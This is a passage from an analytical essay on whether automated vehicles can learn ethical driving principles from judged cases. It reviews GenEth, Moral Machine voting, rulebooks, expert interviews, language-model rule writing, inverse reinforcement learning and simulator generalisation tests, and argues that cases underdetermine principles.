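| Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 | Speed |
| Person ahead, driver has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | Harm |

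The program also reverses every case. If taking control is right, then leaving the driver in charge is wrong, and the same numbers with opposite signs describe a preference that the rule must not endorse. The program then searches for a rule that covers all six cases and none of the six reversals. This technique is called inductive logic programming. The rule consists of clauses, and action $a$ is preferable to action $b$ if at least one clause $j$ satisfies

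$$d_i(a)-d_i(b)\ \ge\ v_{ij}\quad\text{for every duty } i$$

where $d_i(a)$ is how far $a$ satisfies duty $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is the lowest difference that the clause accepts.

At the start, all these bounds are so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. The program raises them step by step until the clause no longer covers any reversed case. If this also excludes a correct case, the program adds a new clause to cover it. After the first case, the rule requires only that the better action be no more than 1 worse for autonomy. The case of the drifting driver contradicts this rule, because the car is right to override him, so the program adds a clause about staying in lane. After four cases, one clause still allows an action that is 3 worse for preventing harm. The case of the person in front of the car lowers that limit to 1.

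In the final rule, an action is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

- It is at least 1 better for staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 better for preventing a collision.
- It is at least 1 better for preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 better for keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 worse for preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 worse for lane, autonomy, speed or harm (the general clause).

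Anderson and Anderson paraphrase the part about speed as an obligation to prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The system learned that exception from the ethicist's verdict on the drive to the hospital.

### Beyond the six cases

The program stops raising a bound once the rule excludes the reversed cases, so the rule covers far more than the cases it came from, and sometimes too much. The only driver in those cases who speeds without an excuse is greatly over the limit, but the speed clause applies to any difference of 1 or more. If a mild speeder is given the same speed values as the driver on the way to hospital, the rule makes the car take control from somebody driving at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, although British police guidance doesn't suggest even a fixed penalty at that speed.

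None of the six cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and somebody's safety either. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and the car considers steering back. Leaving the driver in charge is better by 2 for preventing harm, so it is correct under the harm clause. Steering back is better by 2 for staying in lane, and the lane clause has no condition about harm, so steering back is also correct under the rule. An ethicist who noticed this could add the scene as a seventh case, and the program would have to tighten the lane clause.

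Somebody has to think of that scene first, so the coverage problem returns, but it is much smaller. With five duties and the ranges used here, there are only 18,225 possible patterns of differences. A computer could go through all of them and show the ethicist those for which the rule endorses both actions. Anderson and Anderson gave their program a function that suggests what type of case would refine the rule further.

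They preferred logical clauses to a weighted sum of duties because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture every relation between duties. Fixed weights are enough for these six cases, however. Weights of 2 for lane and harm, and 1 for everything else, reproduce all six verdicts and also let the driver avoid the child.

The ethicist supplies the numbers in each case, but a car would have to work them out from sensor data. Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to other parts of the system, so the principle does not cover estimating probabilities, which Goodall considered the technically hard part of choosing a trajectory.

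### Testing the rules on ethicists

To evaluate the program, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. Eight were about driving, and the rest were about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, and search and rescue. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and there was no question on which most of them disagreed with it.

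This result is weaker than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases the program had learned from, which its rules fit by construction. Only two of the driving questions were new. The test shows that other ethicists mostly shared the verdicts behind the rules, but it provides little evidence of how well the driving rule handles unfamiliar situations.

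The program's ability to detect contradictions seems more useful. If two cases have identical values but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes them, or use a finer scale. Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists disagree. When ethicists do disagree, the program can at least show whether they disagree about which features matter, how strongly those features are present, or how much weight they deserve.

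### Majority votes in place of ethicists

Ethicists who agree with each other may still not represent the public. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, therefore replace the ethicist's verdict with a majority vote. Experts choose the factors that may conflict, and researchers build short scenes that combine them. Members of the public then vote on what should happen in each scene, and a program extracts a rule from the majority verdicts. It produces one version of the rule that a machine can apply and another that a policymaker can read.

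They tried this on 16 scenes from the Moral Machine website, using about 15,500 answers from roughly 1,200 visitors. In each scene, a car has to hit either one person or two. One side is crossing legally and the other illegally, and the sides differ in sex. Half of the scenes include children. The majority always spared the side crossing legally, even in the eight scenes where this meant killing two people instead of one.

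A rule about legality alone would fit all 16 majorities, but the two clauses that the program produced also contain conditions on how many women, men and young people each action spares. These unnecessary conditions are presumably a by-product of the order in which the program tried out bounds. A regulator who adopted the rule as printed would accidentally bring sex and age into the car's decisions. Awad and colleagues quote the German ethics commission on automated driving, which strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features.

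For a more readable policy, they suggest a different search, which starts with the strictest rule and loosens it just enough to include every correct case. They interpret the result as letting an action sacrifice more people if it does better on legality. But their worked table uses invented verdicts from an earlier demonstration, not the public's, and its final rule endorses both options in the first scene. The same calculation with the real majorities gives a much better rule, which requires the preferred action to be at least 3 better on legality and excludes every option that the majority rejected.

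The visitors were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample for policy. They would use public opinion mainly as a tie-breaker when experts can't agree.

### Rules from a trained driver

The same kind of search can start from a trained network's behaviour, roughly as Goodall proposed for his third phase. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, used a car trained by reinforcement learning to cross a small simulated grid with two pedestrians. Its reward ranked the pedestrians' safety above both the passengers' safety and reaching the goal.

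About 36,000 runs yielded 4,000 examples, each pairing the car's surroundings with an action it took or did not take. The program searched about 300 candidate rules and in five seconds found three that together covered about 70% of the examples. Under one of these rules, the car moves fast in a direction if the goal is more than one step away and a pedestrian is more than two steps away.

Veronese and colleagues then let the rules drive the car in 1,000 random scenes. Where no rule applied, the car moved slowly by default.

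| Average per run | Learned policy | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |

Veronese and colleagues conclude that the rules performed slightly better than the policy. The difference for pedestrians is far too small to support this, given how much the runs varied, and the car went from never hitting an obstacle to hitting one in about every third run. They also leave the default movement out of their comparison, but a real car has to do something when no rule applies.

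None of the three rules includes obstacles, although the program could have used them as a condition. The rules therefore describe how the car treats pedestrians but not how it protects its passengers. An engineer who read them as a complete list of the car's priorities would miss one of the three values it had learned.

### Rules in order of priority

The clauses in these extracted rules are not ranked, so they can support two opposite actions. A rulebook avoids this by ranking its rules by priority. Each rule has a score for how badly a path violates it. To compare two paths, a program finds the highest-priority rule that each one breaks, and the better path is the one whose rule has lower priority. If that rule is the same for both, the path that breaks it less is better. A few rules may have equal or undefined rank, such as keeping clear of vehicles on the left and on the right, and then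 the rulebook sometimes does not determine which path is better.

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of them at Motional, compared such a rulebook with ordinary people's judgments of driving. They created 92 traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. They recruited 65 people online, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, showed them pairs of videos of the same scene and asked which drive was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair, and used a preference model to turn these choices into one verdict for each pair.

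Experts had written and ordered the 14 rules without seeing any of these choices. Collisions with vulnerable road users come first, followed by collisions with vehicles and leaving the road, while the speed limit and lane-keeping are near the end. The participants never ranked the rules themselves, so the study measures how well the experts' order predicts people's choices. Fitting the order to the choices remained a large task for later work, because 14 rules form 91 pairs and each pair can stand in three relations, which allows up to $3^{91}$ (about $10^{43}$) rulebooks.

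For comparison, Helou and colleagues trained several models on people's choices. These models used the same 14 violation scores but learned how to combine them. Logistic regression gives each score a fixed weight, a decision tree applies a series of tests to the scores, and a random forest combines the votes of many such trees. The table also gives the models' accuracy on pairs where more than 90% of participants made the same choice and on pairs where the split was 60 to 40 or closer.

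| Model | All pairs | Near-unanimous pairs | Evenly split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for ties | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.5% |

The rulebook alone gave no verdict on 118 pairs and was correct on 78.9% of the others. The median participant agreed with the collective verdicts 84.1% of the time, so none of the models could have done much better.

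An order that experts wrote in advance did about as well as weights fitted to the data. All the models in the table use the same 14 scores and are within six percentage points of each other, so their performance probably depends largely on what the experts chose to measure. The experts may also have guessed the public's priorities correctly.

### Where the order and the crowd differ

In one scene, the car could either pass much too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people who compared the two options preferred straying. Under the rulebook, passing too close is better, because keeping to the correct side ranks above clearance, and no amount of extra clearance can outweigh even a small breach of the higher rule. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches below a threshold that developers could learn from people's choices.

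The trained models made a more disturbing error in another scene, where the car had to hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian. Of 34 people, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle, but both logistic regression and the random forest chose hitting the pedestrian, even though about 14% of all the pairs involved a collision. A model that is right more often overall can still get the most important comparison wrong. The rulebook always ranks hitting a pedestrian as the worst breach, so it can't make this error.

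People's choices also exposed faults in the rules. Participants didn't mind a car passing pedestrians on the pavement at a distance that the rule counted as too close, and they objected to speed near pedestrians on the road more strongly than the rule penalised it. There were no rules about comfort or giving way at crossings. The researchers found these faults by looking at videos where the verdicts made no sense under the existing rules and working out what was missing.

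These results come from sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. The rulebook also has no rule about delay. Staying behind a slow road user at a safe distance breaks none of the 14 rules, so it ranks above every path that crosses a line to overtake, however long the wait.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

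Researchers can also derive principles directly by asking people for their reasons. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They began with open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers split the answers into separate statements, distinguished the recommended behaviour from the reason for it, and sorted the reasons into 13 categories, including compliance with the law, safety, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom.

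The experts then watched a video of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and there is no safe place to pass in sight. The experts said what they thought would happen next and why, and the researchers matched these reasons to the 13 categories.

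Only one expert, the specialist in law, said that the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several others wanted the car to cross the line, arguing that staying behind holds up traffic, makes the cyclist uncomfortable, frustrates the passenger and may create new risks. Suryana and colleagues infer an order of priority from the interviews as a whole. Safety comes first and is not negotiable. Efficiency, comfort and public acceptance matter too, but experts usually mentioned them alongside safety. Compliance with the law is conditional, and when it conflicts with safety or the flow of traffic, it often ranks below them. Their framework therefore allows limited, well-justified departures from the rules.

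These answers aren't a 17 to 1 vote for overtaking, because the questions only asked what the car would do. Some experts brought up what it should do themselves, and some simply predicted that the passenger would take the wheel.

Putting safety first doesn't settle the case either, because experts cited safety on both sides. One wanted the car to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another worried about the disruption a slow car causes. To choose between them, somebody would have to estimate both risks. The framework also doesn't specify how much risk justifies crossing the line or how long a delay is too long. It identifies what a developer should weigh, but a car couldn't apply it as it stands.

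A legislature can define exceptions more precisely. One expert pointed out that British law already allows drivers to overtake a cyclist in this situation if the cyclist is travelling below 10 mph. This is the kind of exception Suryana and colleagues have in mind, and it depends on a speed that a car can measure.

### Language models as rule writers

Interviews take a lot of work, and some researchers now have language models write the rules. *ADRD* (2025) describes a system in which language models use information about driving scenarios and traffic regulations to write a decision tree for the car. The system tests the tree in a highway simulator, and the models revise it based on the results. *ADRD* reports that the trees drove better than conventional reinforcement learning and than Dilu, an earlier system that also relied on explicit knowledge. An engineer can read such a tree and change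 a branch. But because the revisions depend on performance in the simulator, any moral or legal priority that the simulator doesn't measure can get lost.

Other researchers start from the law itself. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes TR2MTL, in which a language model translates traffic rules step by step into metric temporal logic. This is a notation for what must hold at which times. A survey of language models in road safety, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), considers it particularly useful because traffic rules often contain time limits. The Texas rule for a driver who has stopped for a school bus could look like this:

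$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{stopped for bus}\rightarrow(\text{speed}=0\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ (\text{bus moves}\lor\text{signals off}\lor\text{bus driver waves}))\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", $\mathbf{U}$ means "until" and $\lor$ means "or". A program can check every planned path against a formula like this before the car moves.

A translation of a law can be more precise than the law only if the translator adds something. In the American speeding experiment, the programmers had to decide for themselves how much tolerance to allow. A language model's translation also has to include some level of tolerance, and people may not notice that there was a choice.

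Language models also add rules of their own. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) starts from German traffic regulations that other researchers had formalised in logic. It uses ChatGPT to extend both the legal principles and a set of physical ones so that they cover more everyday situations. One added physical rule, that a vehicle may collide if there are obstacles, is harmless. An added legal principle is more questionable because no legislature has passed it. A developer would need to mark such rules clearly and have a lawyer check them. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) also aims to derive requirements for particular scenarios from traffic law.

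Some systems consult a language model about the law when a situation requires it, instead of following a fixed set of rules. LLaDA, also covered in the survey on knowledge integration, adapts a vehicle's driving to the laws and customs of a new place. In another system, a language model revises a learned controller's actions when vehicles merge onto a motorway. This approach is flexible, but an authority has no finished principle to inspect beforehand.

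Most of this work starts from the law, and *ADRD* adds simulator results. GenEth looks for the principle behind people's verdicts on individual cases, which none of these systems does.

### Who supplies the vocabulary

Suppose that a human driver crosses the line to pass the cyclist on an empty road, and an ethicist judges that the car should not intervene. Leaving the driver in charge scores 2 lower than intervening on staying in lane, 2 higher on autonomy, and the same on the other duties. The case of the drifting driver has the same scores but the opposite verdict. GenEth would detect this contradiction, which shows that the five duties are not enough, but it could not work out what is missing. The ethicist would have to name a new feature, such as the delay or the cyclist's comfort.

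A contradiction appears only if somebody happens to enter both cases. In Awad and colleagues' example, each situation appears in two scenes, one where the car swerves and one where it goes straight, with the same result. None of the duties refers to swerving, so the 16 scenes have only eight different descriptions. If visitors had objected to swerving strongly enough to change the majority, pairs of scenes with identical descriptions would have received opposite verdicts. With only one scene from each pair, the program would have attributed the objection to something else, such as age or sex.

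The other methods depend on people in the same way. Veronese and colleagues defined the features the program could use to describe the grid, and experts wrote the 14 rules in the rulebook. Awad and colleagues say that their method provides no way to choose the factors, and that a biased choice can greatly influence the result. Suryana and colleagues come closest to an exception, since their 13 categories emerged from interviews. But the people interviewed were experts who already had words for their reasons, and the researchers decided how to group those reasons.

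Reed and colleagues' objection is therefore partly right, but too broad. Programs have extracted explicit priorities and exceptions from judged cases, including the exception for a drive to the hospital, and a vehicle could apply them to new situations. But they have done so only on a small scale and in terms that people had chosen. A language model might suggest features that an ethicist has overlooked, since its training text contains many complaints about slow traffic and close passes, but someone would still have to decide which of them matter morally.

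*On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, proposes a method for testing the ethics of automated vehicles, which has the same limit. It gives the example of a car with three duties, and assigns −2 to hitting a person, −1 to blocking an ambulance and −0.5 to damaging another car. The car should therefore scrape a parked car to let an ambulance through, but not run anyone over. People who disagree with a test result can submit it as a counterexample, and a learning program adjusts the model. Enough counterexamples could change the −0.5 to −1.5, and the car would then block the ambulance to avoid damaging the parked car. If the car had to mount an empty kerb to let the ambulance past, the model would have no value for that until somebody added one.

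## Why the same cases support different principles

Suppose a developer describes every occasion for breaking a traffic rule by three yes-or-no features: whether breaking it lowers the total risk, whether it saves time, and whether anyone is on the stretch of road the car would enter. These features give eight possible situations, and people have judged five of them. A principle that fits must match all five judgements, but it can give either answer in each of the other three situations, so $2^3 = 8$ different principles fit. In each unjudged situation, four of them allow the car to break the rule and four forbid it.

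With $n$ features and judgements on $k$ different situations, the number of rules that fit is

$$2^{\,2^n-k}$$

Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 situations, and judgements on 1,000 of them still leave $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, rules that fit. Only judgements on all 1,024 would leave a single rule, and the car could then look up every answer without using the rule. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and isn't enough to establish which is true.

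### A cyclist and a red light

Most of those 17 million rules are arbitrary lists that nobody would propose, but sensible principles can also fit the same cases. Suppose that the cars in a set of recordings cross a solid line to pass a cyclist when the oncoming lane is clear. They stay behind when somebody is coming, and they never cross the line for no reason. Suppose also that passing promptly with plenty of room is safer than leading a queue of impatient drivers. Two principles then fit everything in the recordings:

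- Break a rule when that lowers the total risk.
- Break a rule when it saves time and nobody is near, meaning on the stretch of road that the car would enter.

The two principles conflict at a red light on an empty road at night. Driving through would save time and nobody is near, so the time-saving principle permits it. But it would not lower the risk, because waiting is already very safe and the sensors may have missed a motorcyclist without lights, so the risk principle requires the car to wait. Conversely, only the risk principle permits the car to cross the line when this would leave more room for somebody changing a wheel but save no time.

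Which rule is simpler depends on the features people choose to record. The risk principle uses one feature and its rival uses two, so a preference for simple rules seems to help choose between them. But if the developer had recorded "quick and clear" as a single feature, both would be equally short.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

Imitation learning copies what drivers did at the solid line. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals, expressed as a reward, that would make their behaviour sensible, so that a car can pursue the same goals in situations that were not recorded. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a person writes the reward and a program finds the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell.

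A common version makes the reward a weighted sum of features such as delay, risk and broken rules. It assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose the better action. The program guesses the weights $w$, calculates how drivers with those weights would behave, and adjusts the guess in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{drivers}}\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

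where $f(s_t,a_t)$ lists the features of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. If the recorded drivers cross more lines than the guess predicts, the program makes crossing a line less costly. It stops when the predicted totals match the recorded ones.

Suppose that drivers always cross a solid line to pass a cyclist when this saves 20 seconds, and that each second saved is worth one point. The penalty for breaking a rule could then be anything below 20 points. A car with a penalty of 5 would drive through a red light to save 12 seconds, while a car with a penalty of 19 would wait. If the recorded drivers also stay behind the cyclist whenever passing would save less than 10 seconds, the penalty must be at least 10. That rules out 5 but still allows 19 and also 11, with which the car would drive through the red light. More varied cases can therefore narrow the range, though they may not settle what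 the car does at the light. The calculation also assumes that running a red light is as bad as crossing a solid line, which can't be learned from recordings of drivers passing cyclists.

Some ambiguity remains however many drivers the developer records on the same roads. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. For a standard model of noisy choice, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that describes the remaining ambiguity exactly. Two rewards $r$ and $r'$ produce the same behaviour if

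$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is a discount for later rewards and $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the situation. The extra terms pay a bonus for reaching a situation and take it back when the car leaves, so they don't change which behaviour is best. This is harmless as long as each action keeps leading to the same results. On ice, braking leads somewhere else, the terms no longer cancel, and two rewards that agreed on dry roads can recommend different actions.

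The program can also mistake a driver's circumstances for his values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that if the data omit something that influenced people, the inferred reward can include the effects of their beliefs and constraints. If a driver stays behind the cyclist because of a police camera that isn't in the data, the program may infer that he respects solid lines.

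Despite these problems, the method can work well. Rawat and Rust describe its use in Google Maps, the largest published application they know of, which inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. However, people usually choose routes they like, and a recommendation that misjudges their taste delays them by only a few minutes. Copying the goals of drivers who speed is riskier, because their choices are a poor guide to correct driving and the resulting mistakes can do more harm than a short delay.

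### What a speeding driver wants

The calculations above assume that drivers are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward $R$, which describes the goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and has to solve

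$$p(R)=\pi$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that connects them. A driver who does 36 mph in a 30 mph zone could be any of the following:

| What the driver wants | How he pursues it | What a car with the same goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To save time, at some risk | Competently | Drive at 36 mph |
| To keep to the limit | Badly, because he misjudges his speed | Drive at 30 mph |
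| To do exactly what he does | Competently | Copy him in everything |
| Nothing | From habit | Anything at all |
| To lose time and avoid risk | Perversely, by always choosing the worst action for that goal | Crawl |

All five descriptions can predict his driving perfectly. The last three are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together. A program for the driver who wants exactly what he does needs his behaviour plus a few lines of code, which is close to the minimum for any explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little code, so the perverse driver is about as simple as the competent one. A realistic account would have to specify when the driver misjudges his speed and by how much,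 which probably makes it longer.

The results for the silly explanations are proved, assuming a reasonable programming language, but the claim that the realistic explanation is more complex is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

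Recording the driver on more roads may not help. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, watching someone who always chooses perfectly in enough different environments would reveal the person's goals, apart from their scale. This can fail when the person makes mistakes. A developer might install a warning sound and find that the driver slows down when he hears it. He may have misjudged his speed, which is the more natural explanation, or he may dislike the sound. We would choose between these explanations using what we already believe about people.

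Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that people also need them to understand each other. They see their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be the case. They suggest that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, may still be sufficient to learn goals.

Collecting judgements instead of recordings reduces the problem, because it is more plausible that people usually score driving by what they think is right than that they usually drive that way. But a rater's score is also behaviour and can be mistaken. The two college raters' choices, for example, could have reflected either omission bias or noise.

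### Cases that separate the rivals

Underdetermination is easiest to reduce when someone knows which principles to tell apart. The risk principle and the time-saving principle give the same answer in four of the eight situations described by the three features. If the recordings contain only those four, asking people about the red light at night adds a fifth. If they say the car should wait, their answer rules out the time-saving principle, the strongest alternative to the risk principle. Eight rules still fit the five cases, as in the count at the beginning.

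Well-chosen cases can rule out competing principles quickly. If each case eliminates half of those that remain, ten cases are enough to choose between about 1,000. This works only if the list of principles includes the right one and people agree about each case. GenEth, the program that learned from an ethicist's verdicts, suggests which type of case to ask about next. Recordings of ordinary driving are much less useful, because drivers who wait at an empty junction may do so out of principle, out of habit or for fear of a camera.

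### Networks in unfamiliar situations

The same ambiguity arises when networks learn to drive, but the rules are much simpler and researchers can measure the result. In the driving simulator CARLA, roadworks normally come with a warning sign and cones. "Change lanes when there is a warning sign" and "change lanes when the lane is blocked" both fit these cases. A tester can find out which rule a network has learned by removing the sign and leaving the lane blocked.

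Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, did this with seven learned driving systems. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes of a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other changes something the systems had not met in training. The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. For the four strongest systems, the table shows how far a combined score for driving quality and success fell:

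| What changed | Average drop |
|---|---|
| The car needs a new behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| The car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle | 33.6% |
| The car has to brake for something unfamiliar | 7.2% |
| An irrelevant object appears and the car should ignore it | Small |

The roadworks show the ambiguity most clearly. The score of one driving system, TransFuser++, fell from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. The score of another, PlanT 2.0, fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were missing but the large sign was still there. Poor vision can't explain PlanT 2.0's failure, because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. The two systems had apparently learned to respond to different cues from the same kind of scene, the sign and the cones, instead of to the blocked lane.

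More encouragingly, performance dropped only slightly when the systems had to brake for unfamiliar things. Several systems braked for deer and zebras, which they had never encountered, although they often failed to brake for pigs and crocodiles. They had learned something broader than "brake for pedestrians" but narrower than "brake for anything alive".

A rule-based driver lost only 1.7%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenes, so its result shows that the scenes are solvable rather than that written rules generalise better. They also limit their claims to simulation. Commercial fleets train on far more data than these research systems, and Waymo's safety record would be hard to explain if its cars failed this often. *Safe2Drive* (2026) nevertheless reports similar weaknesses in two strong research systems, also in simulation. Both systems coped badly with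 narrowed lanes at roadworks, reacted unsafely when pedestrians stepped out late, and ran red lights in clear weather.

Additional training can change which rule a network learns. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a system that learned from situations in which its own driving was about to go wrong. On the unfamiliar *Fail2Drive* routes, its success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than that of SimLingo, one of the four systems in the table. It also stopped at fully blocked roads, which were missing from its training. The paper's hypothesis is that the near-failures taught the system to stop whenever something blocks the way. Like the red light at night, these cases were informative because a network that relied on a familiar cue would have got them wrong.

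A test can also fail to distinguish between principles. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a network's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The network received the road layout and its own speed, but nothing about current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras. It drove more cautiously where traffic is usually dense, which avoids many collisions in a test that lasts four seconds. A high NAVSIM score therefore fits both "react to the cars around you" and "be careful at this junction". The score fell much further on Bench2Drive, where drives are longer and the network's actions affect what happens next.

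*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that networks can also follow remembered routes. At a wide Boston junction without lane markings, two networks that had trained on drives through it followed the recorded path. Of the versions that had trained elsewhere, one drifted left and the other turned right and drove off the road. Löwens and colleagues found no support for the idea that networks overfit to particular places, so the evidence conflicts.

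### Stating the assumptions openly

When the example cases fit several principles, a developer can choose between them by stating an explicit assumption. Research on inverse reinforcement learning already does this. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with all the rewards that fit a behaviour and narrows them with explicit assumptions, such as that only a few things matter. A developer of driving software could assume that anyone who exceeds the limit without an emergency is making a mistake. This would rule out the driver in the table who competently accepts more risk to save time.

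*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) tested the idea with British law. It translated parts of the Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority into logical rules, and rewarded a driving model during training for actions that satisfied them. The share of rule checks that the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, so failures fell by about two-thirds.

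The result shows that explicit rules can influence what a network learns from its cases, at least in the situations the rules cover. But the model was tested on the same rules it was rewarded for following, so the figures don't show whether it learned the purpose of the rules or would recognise when breaking one is right. A stated assumption can also be wrong, but other people can at least read it and object.

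### Knowledge from text

Language models learn from books, laws and arguments about right and wrong, where people often state principles directly. A driving model built on a language model could therefore have learned why solid lines exist from text rather than from traffic. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes such models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations because of their broad knowledge of the world.

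The *Fail2Drive* results are mixed on this. SimLingo uses a vision-language model, but its combined score still fell by 23.1%. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, it collided in 87% of the runs and often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Orion, which also contains a language model, had the smallest drop of the seven at 7.7%, but it started from a much lower score. Knowledge learned from text evidently does not always affect how a model drives.

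*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models' knowledge of traffic rules directly, using multiple-choice questions about rules from five countries at five levels of difficulty. At the highest level, one rule requires an action and another forbids it. The models' accuracy fell as the difficulty rose, especially when rules conflicted, while human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of the questions correctly. Further training on such questions improved the models considerably. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers used a fixed principle of priority to determine the correct answers, and the drivers' near-perfect score suggests that these conflicts were not very controversial. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply an accepted order of priority, which is easier than finding one where people disagree.

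In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model on a case without an agreed answer, the cyclist on a road with a double solid line. They compared its decisions with and without a list of human reasons, such as safety and fairness, in its instructions. The list moved the model's decisions towards what experts had recommended, though the model responded to some changes in the situation more than to others. So the model could use principles in a decision, but it came closer to the experts when people told it which ones to consider. A separate problem is that the explanation a model writes may not describe what produced its decision.

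Some people think language is unnecessary. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that systems trained on millions of hours of driving develop suitable responses to situations such as roadworks and emergency vehicles without anyone programming them. This may well be true, but the same response can follow from different principles. A car that pulls over for an ambulance may have learned to help people in danger or to avoid flashing lights.

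### Judgement without principles

Moral particularists question whether good judgement needs principles. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher best known for this view, argues that a feature that counts for an action in one situation can count against it in another. An empty road is normally a reason to drive on. But if it is empty because the fire brigade has closed it after a gas leak, the emptiness is a reason to stop. A defender of principles would add an exception for closed roads. Particularists expect the exceptions never to end, and think good judgement requires considering each situation as a whole.

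If particularists are right, Reed and colleagues require the vehicle to have something that good human drivers may also lack. A large neural network would suit particularism quite well, since the effect of each feature can depend on all the others.

Research on driving provides only indirect evidence. The rulebook predicted people's choices almost as well as the trained models did, which suggests that ordinary driving judgements are fairly regular. But the random forest, which can capture interactions between features, did best. Neither result shows whether a short list of principles would be enough in the rare situations that matter most.

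Particularism also doesn't remove the ambiguity, because three unjudged situations can still receive eight combinations of verdicts even if nobody writes down any rules. People learn good judgement partly by being praised, corrected and argued with, and a network trained only on traffic gets none of this. The networks in *Fail2Drive* typically kept following the lane when they reached a blocked road, which is a poor substitute for judgement.

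### From cases alone

The evidence supports the claim that a vehicle cannot derive ethical principles from cases alone. Judgements about cases can rule out many principles, but more than one will fit as long as some situations remain unjudged. Recordings of ordinary driving are even weaker evidence, because they don't distinguish what drivers want from the mistakes they make. Reed and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that a vehicle "will not derive" ethical principles from its training cases, and further still when they say that a goal function "cannot be 'learned'" and that humans must construct it.

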